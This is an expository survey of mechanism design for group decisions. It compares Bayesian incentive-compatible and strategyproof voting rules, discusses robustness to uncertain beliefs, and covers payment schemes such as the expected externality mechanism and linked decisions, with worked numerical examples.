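Börgers and Postl calculated how much payoff the restaurant-goers lose because the rule must give them a reason to be honest. They divided the possible values of the compromise into 80 equally spaced types and used linear programming, a method for maximising a linear function under linear constraints, to find the best BIC rule. With uniform values and equal weights, this rule chooses the compromise in almost the same cases as the efficient rule. It differs mainly in never choosing the compromise if either partner values it at about 0.07 or less. The partners' total payoff is only about 0.015 per cent below the efficient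 one. The loss was under 0.025 per cent for all 100 distributions of values they tested.

Unequal weights increase the efficiency loss. When the efficient rule doesn't pick the compromise, it always picks the favourite of the partner with the larger weight, but the designer must sometimes pick the other partner's favourite to keep both honest. The loss rises to about 5 per cent at some weights and falls again as one partner's weight approaches 1, because the efficient rule then seldom picks the compromise and depends less on honest reports.

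These figures come from one small setting, with rankings that both partners know. Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem shows that any rule that keeps voters honest loses some efficiency unless it is dictatorial. They leave the size of that loss and the best BIC rule as open questions in their general model. A group that decides many similar questions together can make the loss small.

Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which a group would unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule. They propose a further test, durability, for rules that a group would keep.

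### Comparing a voter with himself

Ex ante efficiency also depends on comparing a voter's utilities across his possible types, which voters never have to do when they vote. For example, a voter might have utilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0 as one type and 0.3, 0.15 and 0 as another. The ex ante calculation gives his preferences three times as much weight in the first case, so an efficient rule gives him more influence there, but a BIC rule can hardly ever treat the two types differently.

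Such comparisons make sense if utilities have a natural unit. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of choosing a site for a public facility, where a voter's utility could be measured by his travel time or cost. Someone who does not yet know where he will live can reasonably care more about cases where the journey would be long. But if utilities only describe a voter's attitudes to risk once he knows his type, their scale has no meaning across types, and the calculation needs further justification.

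With two alternatives, the impossibility depends entirely on this comparison. If every voter, whatever their type, gets utility 1 from their preferred alternative and 0 from the other, then adding up utilities with equal weights is the same as counting votes, so majority rule is both efficient and strategyproof.

Interim efficiency also avoids the comparison, without fixing the scale. It considers each type separately, so the weights can depend on voters' types. Suppose a voter whose two payoffs differ by d gets a weight of 1/d. Each voter then adds 1 more to the weighted sum when his side wins than when it loses, so majority rule maximises the sum. Majority rule is therefore interim efficient among all rules, including those that are not BIC, and the theorem fails if interim efficiency replaces ex ante efficiency.

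Börgers and Postl, like Kim, set every type's utility at 1 for its best alternative and 0 for its worst. Even with this normalisation, the efficient rules fail to be BIC when there are three or more alternatives. They argue that the normalisation loses little generality, because the designer can express any difference in the importance of types by changing their probabilities.

Börgers and Postl also tried two examples of weights that depend on types. If a partner's weight equals his value for the compromise, reporting a higher value, up to 1/2, makes both his favourite and the compromise more likely, so everyone with a value below 1/2 would rather claim 1/2. If his weight instead falls from 1 to 0 as his value rises, a partner with a value below 1/2 does best to claim 0. They expect most type-dependent weights to fail, but they do not prove it. Kikuchi and Koriyama also leave open what happens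 in their model under interim or ex post efficiency instead of ex ante efficiency.

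## When the voters' beliefs are varied or unknown

The cut-off in Kim's high-low rule suits only one distribution of utilities, so the designer has to know what the voters believe about one another. If he is unsure of these beliefs, he can require that honest voting be optimal under several priors, or under all of them. Fewer rules meet this requirement as he adds more priors.

### Every possible prior

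A rule that is BIC for every prior is strategyproof. Take any voter, any true type U, any false report V and any profile W of the other voters' types. One possible prior makes it certain that the others have the types W. Under that prior, the voter's average over the others' reports has only one term, so the BIC condition becomes

> U · f(U, W) ≥ U · f(V, W).

This is the condition for strategyproofness at W. Since U, V and W are arbitrary, no voter can gain by misreporting at any profile.

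Ruling out beliefs that are certain does not help the designer. Suppose that the voter's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that a lie would gain him g against W. If he gives W a probability of 1 − ε, the lie gains him at least (1 − ε)g − ε on average, which is positive when ε is small. Often much less confidence is enough to make lying worthwhile. In the Borda count for two voters with ties broken evenly, a voter who ranks a over b over c and has u = 0.8 gains 0.2 by reporting b over a over c if the other ballot is c over b over a. If the other five ballots are equally likely, the same lie lowers his payoff by 0.12 on average across them. The lie raises his expected payoff once he gives c over b over a a probability above 3/8, compared with 1/6 under the uniform prior.

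So the impossibility results for strategyproof rules apply again. With three or more alternatives, a unanimous rule must be a dictatorship or, if it uses lotteries, a random dictatorship.

Ledyard (1978), in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, connected the two standards early on. He started from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and a similar result by Leonid Hurwicz about trade. Hurwicz had shown that in some economies, every decentralised procedure that selects Pareto-optimal allocations and lets people decline to trade gives someone a reason to misreport. Ledyard asked whether people still have such reasons when they don't know one another's preferences. Reporting honestly is best for them under all priors only if it is a dominant strategy.

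In *Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) let people disagree about the probabilities and be unsure of each other's beliefs. A type in their framework includes a person's beliefs as well as his preferences, and a type space lists the types that each person might have. They asked when a goal that the designer can achieve in Bayesian equilibrium on every type space can also be achieved ex post, meaning that nobody who reports honestly regrets it after learning everyone's type. For voters who care only about their own ranking or utilities, the ex post condition is the same as strategyproofness.

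They proved that the two are equivalent in what they call separable environments. These include every case in which the goal is a function, with one outcome for each profile of preferences, and cases in which payments are unrestricted and money adds to each person's payoff at a constant rate. The equivalence can fail if the goal is a correspondence, which allows several acceptable outcomes at the same profile, or if payments have to balance.

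### Voters who expect others to agree with them

Majumdar and Sen's impossibility theorem for generic priors assumes that a voter learns nothing about the others' rankings from his own. In the 2015 version of their article, Bhargava and colleagues study voters who expect some agreement. Their condition, top-set correlation, requires that for every k, a voter thinks it more likely that all the others have the same k best alternatives as he does than that they all have any other particular set of k best alternatives. For example, a chess journalist who ranks Carlsen over Kramnik over Aronian must think it more likely that all his colleagues put Carlsen first than that they all put Kramnik first. The condition is weak because it restricts only beliefs about cases in which all the other voters have the same k best alternatives.

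One simple rule is OBIC under all such beliefs. Let a be the status quo, which the group replaces only with an alternative that every voter ranks first. A voter whose favourite is b gets b if all the others rank b first, and otherwise a. If he names c instead, he gets c if all the others rank c first, and otherwise a. He likes c less than b and thinks the others are less likely to agree on it, so he never wants to name c. The rule is not strategyproof, since a voter who ranks b over c over a would name c if he knew that everyone else had done so. It is also not OBIC for generic independent priors. Voters who rank b over c over a and voters who rank c over b over a would then hold the same beliefs, and one of the two types could gain by naming the likelier alternative.

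The rule also keeps alternative a when everyone ranks it last but the voters disagree about what should replace it. Bhargava and colleagues therefore consider a larger class of rules under a weaker requirement, that a rule be OBIC for some correlated belief and for all beliefs close to it, so that small errors in the belief do not matter. Under independent beliefs with three or more alternatives, dictatorships are the only unanimous rules without lotteries that meet this requirement. Under top-set correlation, every neutral rule that satisfies elementary monotonicity meets it, with suitable beliefs near the uniform prior. They also find a necessary and sufficient condition for unanimous rules in general, which is close to requiring only that no false report does at least as well as the truth at every profile and better at some.

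The order of the steps matters here. Bhargava and colleagues start from a rule and show that suitable beliefs exist. They do not start from a given correlated prior and find the rules that suit it, and they doubt that this question has an interesting general answer. The beliefs may also be ones that no common prior could produce. The Borda count for two voters, with voter 1's ranking breaking ties, illustrates the problem. Write μ(R, S) for the prior probability that voter 1 has the ranking R and voter 2 the ranking S. OBIC then requires, among other things:

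- μ(abc, cba) ≥ μ(abc, bca), or voter 1 with the ranking abc might report acb.
- μ(abc, bca) ≥ μ(acb, bca), or voter 2 with the ranking bca might report cba.
- μ(acb, bca) ≥ μ(acb, cba), or voter 1 with the ranking acb might report abc.
- μ(acb, cba) ≥ μ(abc, cba), or voter 2 with the ranking cba might report bca.

The last probability in the list is also the first, so all four must be equal. Under a common prior, the inequalities therefore hold only as equalities, and the rule stops being incentive compatible after a small change in the prior. If the two voters have different priors, each voter's two inequalities can hold strictly. Bhargava and colleagues do not consider the need for different priors a serious drawback, because the beliefs they construct can be arbitrarily close to a common prior.

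Positive correlation of a natural kind can also make honesty less attractive, because the slack it creates in the incentive constraints may not be where a given rule needs it. Suppose that a voter who ranks a over b over c thinks that the other voter has the same ranking with probability 0.30, each ranking one adjacent swap away with 0.20, each ranking two swaps away with 0.12, and the opposite ranking with 0.06. Every other type holds the corresponding beliefs, so a common prior exists, and it satisfies top-set correlation. Under the Borda count with evenly broken ties, an honest ballot elects a with probability 0.74 and b with 0.24. If he puts b last, the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.04. If a is worth 1 to him and c is worth 0, the lie raises his expected payoff when b is worth less than 0.3, because b is a's strongest rival.

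### Voters drawn from one population

An organiser of a large election may know nothing that distinguishes one voter from another. He can then suppose that each voter regards the others' rankings as independent draws from one distribution, without knowing which distribution. Andrew McLennan showed in 2011 that this does not help. As Leung, Lui and Pass (2018), in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, state the result, the rule must be a random dictatorship with equal chances under these conditions:

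- There are at least three alternatives, and the rule may use lotteries.
- Voters report rankings, and the rule treats all voters alike.
- The rule never picks an alternative that everyone ranks below some other one.
- For every distribution of the others' rankings, honesty is best for every utility function.

The argument about a prior that makes one profile certain does not prove this theorem. If the others' rankings are draws from one distribution, a voter can be certain of them only if they are all the same. A different argument covers the mixed profiles. Take three voters, and suppose that one of them swaps the neighbouring alternatives a and b on his ballot. Let d(R, S) be the resulting change in the probability of a third alternative c when the other two report R and S. Honesty for both the original and the swapped ranking requires the average change to be zero. If each of the others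 has the ranking R with probability t and S otherwise, this means that

t² · d(R, R) + 2t(1 − t) · d(R, S) + (1 − t)² · d(S, S) = 0 for every t between 0 and 1.

Setting t to 1 gives d(R, R) = 0, and setting t to 0 gives d(S, S) = 0. The rule treats voters alike, so d(R, S) = d(S, R), and the two mixed cases cannot cancel each other. Therefore d(R, S) must also be zero. Similar polynomials give the same result for larger groups. A swap therefore changes only the probabilities of the two alternatives involved, at every profile, and the proof can then use Gibbard's analysis of swaps.

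For rules without lotteries, one distribution is usually enough to produce the impossibility. A polynomial of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of distributions of measure zero. If all of a unanimous rule's polynomials are zero everywhere, the rule is a dictatorship by Mishra's argument, so it does not treat voters alike. Since there are only finitely many rules without lotteries, it follows that for almost every distribution, no unanimous rule that treats voters alike is OBIC when everyone draws from it. The uniform distribution is an exception. The theorem about generic independent priors leaves out this case, where all voters share a distribution.

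Leung and colleagues relax the efficiency condition. For each alternative, they require only one profile at which every voter ranks it first and the rule picks it with probability at least 1 − ε. The probabilities under the rule then differ from those under random dictatorship by at most a constant times ε, and the constant does not grow with the number of voters. A designer who tolerates a small chance of a bad outcome therefore gains very little.

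Restricting how finely voters measure probabilities does make a difference. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) assumes that each voter's probabilities are multiples of some step, such as one per cent, and that the number of voters is large compared with the inverse of that step. Plurality voting still gives some voters a reason to vote insincerely. For example, a voter who ranks c over a over b, and thinks that each of the others ranks either a or b first with equal probability, should vote for a because c has no chance of winning.

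One remedy is to eliminate, in rounds, all alternatives that trail the leader by more than about the square root of the number of voters. A voter with coarse beliefs expects any two alternatives either to be equally popular or to differ by a clear gap, so in a large election he has almost no chance of affecting which alternatives survive a round. He expects the survivors to be equally popular, so in a plurality vote among them he does best to vote for his favorite.

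Voters may still have a tiny incentive to lie. To remove it, Leung and colleagues use, with a very small probability, another rule that strictly punishes lies. This works if voters' utilities for different alternatives also differ by at least a minimum amount. The combined rule can then pick an alternative that everyone ranks below another, but the probability of this shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. Because the rule eliminates alternatives in rounds, a voter can also make an alternative less likely to win by ranking it higher, as in instant-runoff voting.

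### Procedures in which beliefs affect the ballot

The argument about all priors concerns a fixed function from preferences to outcomes. A designer might instead choose a procedure in which voters with the same preferences vote differently when their beliefs differ. In *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, Börgers and Smith (2014) found such a procedure that does better than random dictatorship whatever the voters believe.

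Each voter submits a ranking and a list of acceptable alternatives. If some alternatives are on everybody's list, the procedure draws a voter at random and picks his favourite among them. Otherwise it uses random dictatorship, drawing a voter at random and picking his overall favourite. A voter who lists only his favourite can't do worse than under random dictatorship, because either his favourite is on everybody's list and wins, or the procedure uses random dictatorship anyway.

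Suppose that two voters each have a half chance of being drawn. Voter 1 ranks a over b over c and values b at 0.6. He believes that voter 2 is one of two types:

- With probability q, voter 2 ranks c over b over a and lists both c and b. If voter 1 lists b too, b wins and he gets 0.6. If he lists only a, the draw between a and c is worth 0.5 to him.
- With probability 1 − q, voter 2 ranks b first and lists only b. If voter 1 lists b, it wins for certain and he gets 0.6. If he lists only a, the draw between a and b is worth 0.8.

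Listing b raises his expected payoff by 0.1 in one case and lowers it by 0.2 in the other, so he should list it only if q is above 2/3. Now suppose that the voters have opposite rankings and both value b at 0.6. If they know this, both can list b, and the compromise wins. If each thinks that the other probably ranks b first, neither lists it, and the procedure draws between a and c. Since the same preferences can lead to different outcomes, no single function from preferences to outcomes describes the procedure, and the argument about all priors does not apply to it. The revelation principle still holds, but in the truthful version voters would have to report their beliefs as well as their utilities.

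Börgers and Smith prove that, unless one voter is certain to be drawn, this procedure has an equilibrium for every finite type space in which no type expects less than under random dictatorship and some types expect more. A type's behaviour in this equilibrium does not depend on which other types the analyst adds to the model. The improvement holds in every equilibrium that meets two plausible conditions:

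- Voters list their favourites and rank the listed alternatives honestly.
- When everyone knows everyone's utilities and some alternative is better for all than the random draw, they all list the same such alternative.

Without the second condition, another equilibrium is possible in which nobody lists a compromise and the outcome is the same as under random dictatorship. Börgers and Smith also leave open whether the result holds in a model that allows every conceivable belief about beliefs, rather than only finite type spaces.

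The improvement exists only at the interim stage, when voters judge by their own beliefs. In the example, if voter 1 is wrong about voter 2, he lists b and gets 0.6 instead of the 0.8 the random draw would have given him. Börgers and Smith prove that no procedure with an equilibrium of this consistent kind does at least as well as random dictatorship for every voter at every profile of types, and better for some.

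If the procedure ever departs from random dictatorship, there is a profile at which some alternative x wins less often than random dictatorship would draw a voter who ranks x first. The proof replaces the other voters, one at a time, with types who rank x last, are almost indifferent between the other alternatives, and are sure that they face the remaining original voters and the types already substituted. Each new type cares most about keeping the chance of x down, and could hold it at its previous level by acting as the voter he replaced, so the replacements hardly raise it. The new types all have the same favourite, which is the second choice of one of the voters who rank x first. At the new profile, random dictatorship would give this voter his favourite more often than the procedure does, and his second choice in all other cases, so the procedure makes him worse off.

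Whether the interim improvement counts depends on whether the designer accepts the voters' beliefs. Börgers and Smith note that judging outcomes ex post looks paternalistic, but that the voters' beliefs may contradict one another, in which case some of those beliefs are wrong.

With two alternatives, a cautious designer does not need such procedures. Zhou (2025) shows that if there are no payments and the designer is unsure of the voters' beliefs, strategyproof rules, in particular generalised majority voting, are robustly optimal. Schmitz and Tröger's minority rule suits only a designer who is sure of those beliefs.

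### When averaging adds nothing to payoffs

With two alternatives and independent types, the designer can replace a BIC rule with an ordinal one without changing anyone's interim payoff. A similar equivalence holds in some settings with three or more alternatives if people can make and receive payments. Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent proved in 2010 that for every BIC auction of a single object, there is a strategyproof auction that gives each bidder the same interim expected utility. They assumed that each bidder's value is private and comes from a continuous distribution.

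In *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013) extended this to group decisions with any number of alternatives. In their model, a person's type is a single number x, independent of the others' types, and alternative k gives them a payoff of a_k · x + c_k plus any payment, where a_k and c_k are known constants and a_k is not negative. For every BIC mechanism, there is then a strategyproof mechanism that gives every type the same interim expected utility and yields the same ex ante social surplus.

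Their simplest example has two bidders, each equally likely to have a low or a high value for an object. The table gives a bidder's chance of winning it.

| Bidder's value | Rival's value is low | Rival's value is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| High | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

With suitable payments, this allocation is BIC because a bidder's average chance of winning does not fall as their value rises. It is not strategyproof, because against a low rival the chance falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If the designer instead gives each bidder a 3/8 chance in all four cases, the averages stay the same and the allocation becomes strategyproof.

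The general proof takes the allocation that minimises the expected sum of squared payoff weights among all allocations with the same averages. If a person's weight were lower for a higher type than for a lower one against some profile of the others, it would have to be higher for the higher type against another profile, because the average does not fall with his type. Slightly mixing the outcomes for the two types at both profiles would then leave the averages unchanged and reduce the sum of squares, which contradicts the choice of allocation.

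The two mechanisms may choose alternatives with different interim probabilities. Gershkov and colleagues give an example in which the alternatives are a tunnel, a bridge and no construction, and only the payoffs can match. Someone outside the mechanism who cares whether the group builds the tunnel or the bridge may therefore prefer the BIC version.

The equivalence can also fail if types have more than one dimension. In one of their examples, two units are for sale to two bidders, and each bidder's values for a first and a second unit are equally likely to be (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3). The best BIC auction earns the seller 191/45 on average, and the best strategyproof auction earns 190/45. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Goeree and Kushnir, 2011), an earlier version of the work, lists correlated values among the other cases where the equivalence fails.

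Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, identifies exactly which preferences guarantee the equivalence. The theorem fixes a finite set of types t, a finite set of prizes x, and the utilities u(t, x). Everything else may vary: the number of people, the independent prior, and the alternatives, each of which gives every person a lottery over prizes. The equivalence holds in all these settings if and only if the utilities have the form

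> u(t, x) = M(t) · f(x) + m(t) + g(x).

The term m(t) does not depend on the prize, so it does not affect incentives. Since g(x) is the same for every type, types can differ in how they compare prizes only through the single number M(t).

Voters who all rank a over b over c, with utilities of 1, u and 0, fit this form with M equal to u, f equal to 1 for b and 0 otherwise, and g equal to 1 for a and 0 otherwise. The form can fail if another ranking is possible. Suppose three types have utilities (1, 0.2, 0), (1, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 1, 0) for a, b and c. Compared with the first type, the second values a the same and b at 0.6 more, while the third values a at 0.2 less and b at 0.8 more. These two pairs of differences are not proportional, so a single number M cannot describe all three types.

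When the utility functions do not fit the form, Whitmeyer proves that in some setting with two people and three alternatives, though not necessarily in every setting, a BIC mechanism has no strategyproof counterpart with the same payoffs. Utility functions always fit the form when there are only two types or only two prizes. With at least three of each, the set of utility functions that fit it has measure zero. So even if voters can pay one another, a designer who faces several possible rankings of three alternatives cannot assume that requiring strategyproofness leaves the achievable payoffs unchanged.

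Without payments, Kim's example already shows a cost, since the high-low rule yields a higher total than any unanimous strategyproof rule.

### A prior that everyone shares

Economists usually assume that both the designer and the players know Harsanyi's prior. Bergemann and Morris object that this requires too much common knowledge. Bhargava and colleagues appeal to the Wilson doctrine, named after the economist Robert Wilson, according to which a good mechanism should not depend on the designer or the participants having exactly the right beliefs. Börgers and Smith add that groups often adopt a voting rule long before they know which questions it will decide, so its designer can hardly know what voters will believe on each occasion.

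A poll before the vote also changes beliefs. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2024) shows that if a rule is incentive compatible after players receive extra information about one another's types, it was also incentive compatible before. A voter who has not seen the poll averages over its possible results, and if honesty is best after each of them, it is best on average. The converse fails for the Borda count, for example, when one voter announces his ballot. A designer who is unsure how much voters know should therefore choose a rule that is incentive compatible for the best-informed electorate he considers possible. If voters might know everyone's type, he needs a strategyproof rule.

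Börgers and Li, in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, propose a standard between the two. A mechanism is strategically simple if people can choose well using only their beliefs about the others' preferences and their certainty that the others are rational, without considering what the others believe. Every strategyproof rule is strategically simple.

### Equilibria that nobody wants

BIC makes honesty an equilibrium, but voters may play another one. Suppose that five voters choose between three alternatives by plurality voting with evenly broken ties, and that all rankings are equally likely. Honest voting is an equilibrium by symmetry. But if everyone expects the others to vote only for a or b, one of these will get at least two of the other four votes, so a single vote for c can't make it win or tie. A voter does better voting for whichever of a and b he prefers, since that vote matters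 when the others split evenly. So nobody votes for c, even if all five rank it first. By the same reasoning, there is an equilibrium in which nobody votes for a and another in which nobody votes for b.

Strategyproof rules can have bad equilibria too. In a majority vote between two alternatives, if all five voters prefer a but vote for b, none of them can change the result alone. But an honest ballot is never worse for a voter than any other and is sometimes better, so each can vote honestly without guessing what the rest will do. Under plurality voting with three alternatives, by contrast, a supporter of c has to guess which equilibrium the others are playing.

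Economists distinguish partial implementation, in which at least one of a mechanism's equilibria has the desired outcomes, from full implementation, in which all of them do. Matthew Jackson showed in 1991 that full implementation requires a further condition, Bayesian monotonicity, which allows the designer to break up unwanted equilibria. Players' information about one another can help the designer achieve full implementation. In an example by Yan, the players always have an equilibrium in which they all deceive the designer, so no mechanism fully implements the designer's rule. If one player receives an accurate enough signal about the others' types, he no longer wants to join the deception, and full implementation becomes possible.

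## Adding payments or many decisions

Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem covers a group that makes one decision and whose members cannot pay one another. Under an efficient rule for such a group, some voter can exaggerate without losing anything. If payments are allowed, he can be charged money for exaggerating. If the group makes many decisions, exaggerating on one reduces his influence over the others. In both settings, voters who judge their reports by average results can reach full or nearly full efficiency without a dictator.

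### The expected externality mechanism

Suppose two people are considering a project worth −3, −1 or 2 to each of them, in money. The three values are equally likely, and the two people's values are independent. The efficient rule carries out the project if the reported values add to more than zero. This happens when both report 2, or when one reports 2 and the other −1.

Without payments, the rule is not BIC. A person with value −1 who reports honestly has an expected payoff of −1/3, because the project goes ahead whenever the other person has value 2. If he reports −3 instead, the project never goes ahead and his payoff is 0.

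In 1979 the economist Kenneth Arrow and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published a remedy in separate works. Each person receives a payment equal to the average effect of his report on everybody else, which is called its expected externality. With two people, this is the value that the other person can expect to get from the decision:

- If someone reports 2, the project goes ahead when the other has 2 or −1, so the expected externality is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.
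- If he reports −1, it goes ahead only when the other has 2, which gives 2/3.
- If he reports −3, it never goes ahead, which gives 0.

Each person receives the figure for his own report and pays the figure for the other's. For example, if the first person reports 2 and the second reports −1, the project goes ahead and the first pays the second 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Since one person pays what the other receives, the budget balances whatever they report.

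The amount a person pays for the other's report averages 1/3, whatever he reports himself. His expected payoffs are therefore as follows.

| True value | Reports 2 | Reports −1 | Reports −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| −1 | −2/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| −3 | −2 | −2/3 | −1/3 |

Each type does best by reporting honestly. A person whose value is −1 but who claims −3 still avoids an expected loss of 1/3 from the project, but he now gives up a payment of 2/3.

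With n people, the expected externality g(r) of a report r is the sum of everyone else's expected values from the decision. Each person receives the g of his own report and pays 1/(n − 1) of the g of each other person's report. His expected payoff from any report is then the whole group's expected total value from the resulting decision, minus a constant. The rule picks the decision with the highest total for the reported values, so reporting his true value maximizes his expected payoff.

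### What the money does and what the averaging does

Payments are the main reason the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here. The theorem assumes that voters may rank the outcomes in any order. Here an outcome consists of a decision and a list of payments, and everybody prefers more money to less for a given decision. The model also assumes that utility is linear in money, so an extra unit is worth the same to a person whatever the decision and however much he already has.

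With preferences restricted in this way, an efficient choice of project can be strategyproof without a dictator. Payments named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves achieve this. In the example, an outsider could pay each person the other's reported value whenever the project goes ahead. Each person's payoff is then the project's total value, so honesty is best for him whatever the other reports.

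The outsider loses money, however. He pays out 4 when both report 2, and 1 when one reports 2 and the other −1, an average of 2/3. A fixed fee of 1/3 from each person would cover this average, but he would still have a deficit in some cases and a surplus in others.

In this example, no payments between the two people can make the efficient rule strategyproof. Suppose that person 1 receives x from person 2 when the project goes ahead, and y when it does not. The payment can depend on the reports only through the decision, because otherwise someone could change it in his favour without changing the decision. If person 1 values the project at −1 and person 2 reports 2, person 1 gets x − 1 by being honest and y by claiming −3. So x must be at least y + 1. By the same argument, person 2 must also receive at least 1 more when the project goes ahead than when it does not. Both conditions cannot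 hold, because whatever one person receives, the other pays.

Averaging removes this conflict. A person's compensation only has to match the average effect of his report, so it can now depend on that report alone. The other person can then pay it without changing his own incentives, because his report does not affect the amount. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, likewise say that in the 1979 result, moving from dominant strategies to Bayesian equilibrium made outside subsidies unnecessary. The equivalence between BIC and strategyproof mechanisms with payments concerns expected payoffs and does not extend to exact budget balance.

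*Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 1990) gives an exception. If each person has only two possible types, there are always payments that balance the budget and make the efficient rule strategyproof. In the example, if the value −3 were impossible, the efficient rule would be strategyproof without any payments.

### When people may refuse to take part

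A person who values the project at −3 expects to lose 1/3 under the expected externality mechanism, even though the project never goes ahead when he has that value. He would stay out if doing so stopped the project. The mechanism therefore suits groups that can require their members to take part.

Different payments solve the problem in this example. Suppose that a person who reports 2 pays 1 to the other person if the other reports −1, and that there are no other payments. People with the values 2, −1 and −3 then expect payoffs of 1, 0 and 0, and nobody gains by lying. But a person with the value 2 expects the same payoff if he reports −1, and a person with the value −1 expects the same payoff if he reports −3.

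Myerson and Satterthwaite (the same Satterthwaite who proved the voting theorem) show that this solution is generally unavailable when values vary continuously. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Their values for it are independent, with positive density on two intervals that overlap. Then no mechanism can satisfy all of the following without an outside subsidy:

- Honesty is BIC.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.
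- Each trader, knowing his own value, expects at least as much as he would get without trading.

Suppose that both values are uniform between 0 and 1. For trade to be efficient, a buyer with value v should trade with probability v. Under BIC, his expected payoff must rise with v at a rate equal to this probability, so it is v²/2 above that of a buyer with value 0, or 1/6 on average. By symmetry, the seller must also expect 1/6 more on average than a seller with value 1. If nobody expects a loss, the two must together expect at least 1/3 on average, but efficient trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

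Without a subsidy, the best mechanism transfers the object only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain from trade is then 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible gain. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure that achieves this gain in equilibrium. Both traders name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two.

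As in the project example, gaps between possible values can make efficient trade possible. If the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, they can trade efficiently at a price of 2 whenever both agree. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that, when utility is not linear, efficient trade is also possible if the traders are sufficiently averse to risk or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough.

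### When a person's type affects his beliefs

The expected externality mechanism assumes that each person's beliefs about the others' types do not depend on his own type. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1982), in *Bayesian incentive compatible beliefs*, show that efficiency and budget balance remain possible if this is true of at least one person. With correlated beliefs, whether both are possible depends on the number of people.

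For two people, d'Aspremont and colleagues take a problem like the project example, in which no balanced payments make the efficient rule strategyproof, and suppose that each person is almost certain of the other's type. Averaging over the other's types then makes hardly any difference, because nearly all the weight falls on one type, so no balanced payments make the rule BIC either. The same holds for all beliefs close to these. With three or more people and finitely many types, balanced payments make the efficient rule BIC for nearly all priors.

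A third person can help by taking the other side of a bet that rewards honesty. Suppose person 1 thinks person 2 will report a high value with probability 0.6 if person 1's own value is high, and 0.4 if it is low. The designer gives person 1 a bet that depends on his report. If he reports high, he wins 1 when person 2 reports high and loses 1 otherwise. If he reports low, he gets the opposite bet. He expects to win 0.2 if he is honest and lose 0.2 if he lies. With high enough stakes, this outweighs anything he could gain by lying about the project. Person 3 takes the other side, which gives him no reason to lie because his report does not affect the bet. With only two people, person 2 would have to take the other side, and he could then win the bet by misreporting.

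Such payments can also support inefficient rules. d'Aspremont and Crémer (2024), in *Bayesian implementation, efficiency, and independence classes*, explain that if beliefs vary enough with people's types, balanced payments can make any decision rule BIC. But the stakes may have to be very high. If person 1's two probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, a lie would cost him only 0.04 per unit staked. Deterring a lie that gains him 1/3 would take a stake of more than 8, and the required stake would grow without limit as the probabilities got closer. People who dislike risk or have little money would not accept such bets, and the designer would need to know their beliefs very precisely.

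### Many decisions instead of money

Many groups cannot use money to settle votes, but they often have more than one decision to make. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, show that such groups can link those decisions to obtain honest reports about strength of preference.

The first example has two voters who choose between a and b. Each voter's value for b, compared with a, is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The group would ideally choose b if the two values add up to more than zero, choose a if they add up to less, and toss a coin if they add up to zero. This rule is not BIC, because a voter with the value 1 would always claim 2. The best BIC rule that treats the voters alike and the alternatives alike is ordinary voting, with a coin toss when the voters disagree.

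Now suppose there are two such decisions, with independent values. Each voter must declare a strong preference on one and a weak preference on the other. A voter who cares more about one decision does best to say so. If he cares equally about both, he declares the strong preference on one of them at random. In a 2004 extended version of their article, Jackson and Sonnenschein calculate that when the voters disagree and one cares more than the other, the one who cares less wins half the time with separate votes and a quarter of the time with the linked procedure. If a is worth 0, the voters' total expected payoff per decision is 12/16 with separate votes, 13/16 with linked ones and 14/16 under the ideal rule.

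With enough decisions, the group can come as close to the ideal as it likes. Suppose there are 100 decisions. Each voter reports a value for every decision but has to use each of the four values exactly 25 times, as often as the prior predicts. The group then applies the ideal rule to each decision separately, as if the reports were true.

A voter can still exaggerate, but only by understating his preference somewhere else. Raising his report from 1 to 2 increases the probability of b from 5/8 to 7/8. If his value is 1 on one decision and 2 on another, and he swaps the two reports, he gains 1/4 × 1 on the first and loses 1/4 × 2 on the second.

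### Why the quota works for any efficient rule

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this method works for much more than votes between two alternatives. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The group faces many independent copies of the same decision, with finitely many alternatives and types.
- Each voter's payoff depends only on his own type, the voters' types are independent, and payoffs add up across decisions.
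- The designer knows the distribution of each voter's types.
- The target rule is ex ante Pareto efficient for a single decision.

Under these conditions, the mechanism with quotas has an equilibrium in which voters are nearly honest. As the number of decisions grows, the probability that the outcome of any given decision differs from the target goes to zero.

The proof relies on the efficiency of the target rule. Suppose a voter shuffles his true types among several decisions, reporting his type for one decision as his type for another. The other voters face each of his reported types as often as before, so their expected payoffs do not change. If he gained from the shuffle, building it into the target rule would make him better off without harming anyone else. An efficient rule cannot be improved in this way, so he cannot gain from shuffling.

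Some lies are unavoidable, because a voter's true values seldom match the quota exactly. In the example with 100 decisions, he has to misreport about 7 on average. The share of forced lies is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of decisions, so it falls to about 0.7 per cent with 10,000.

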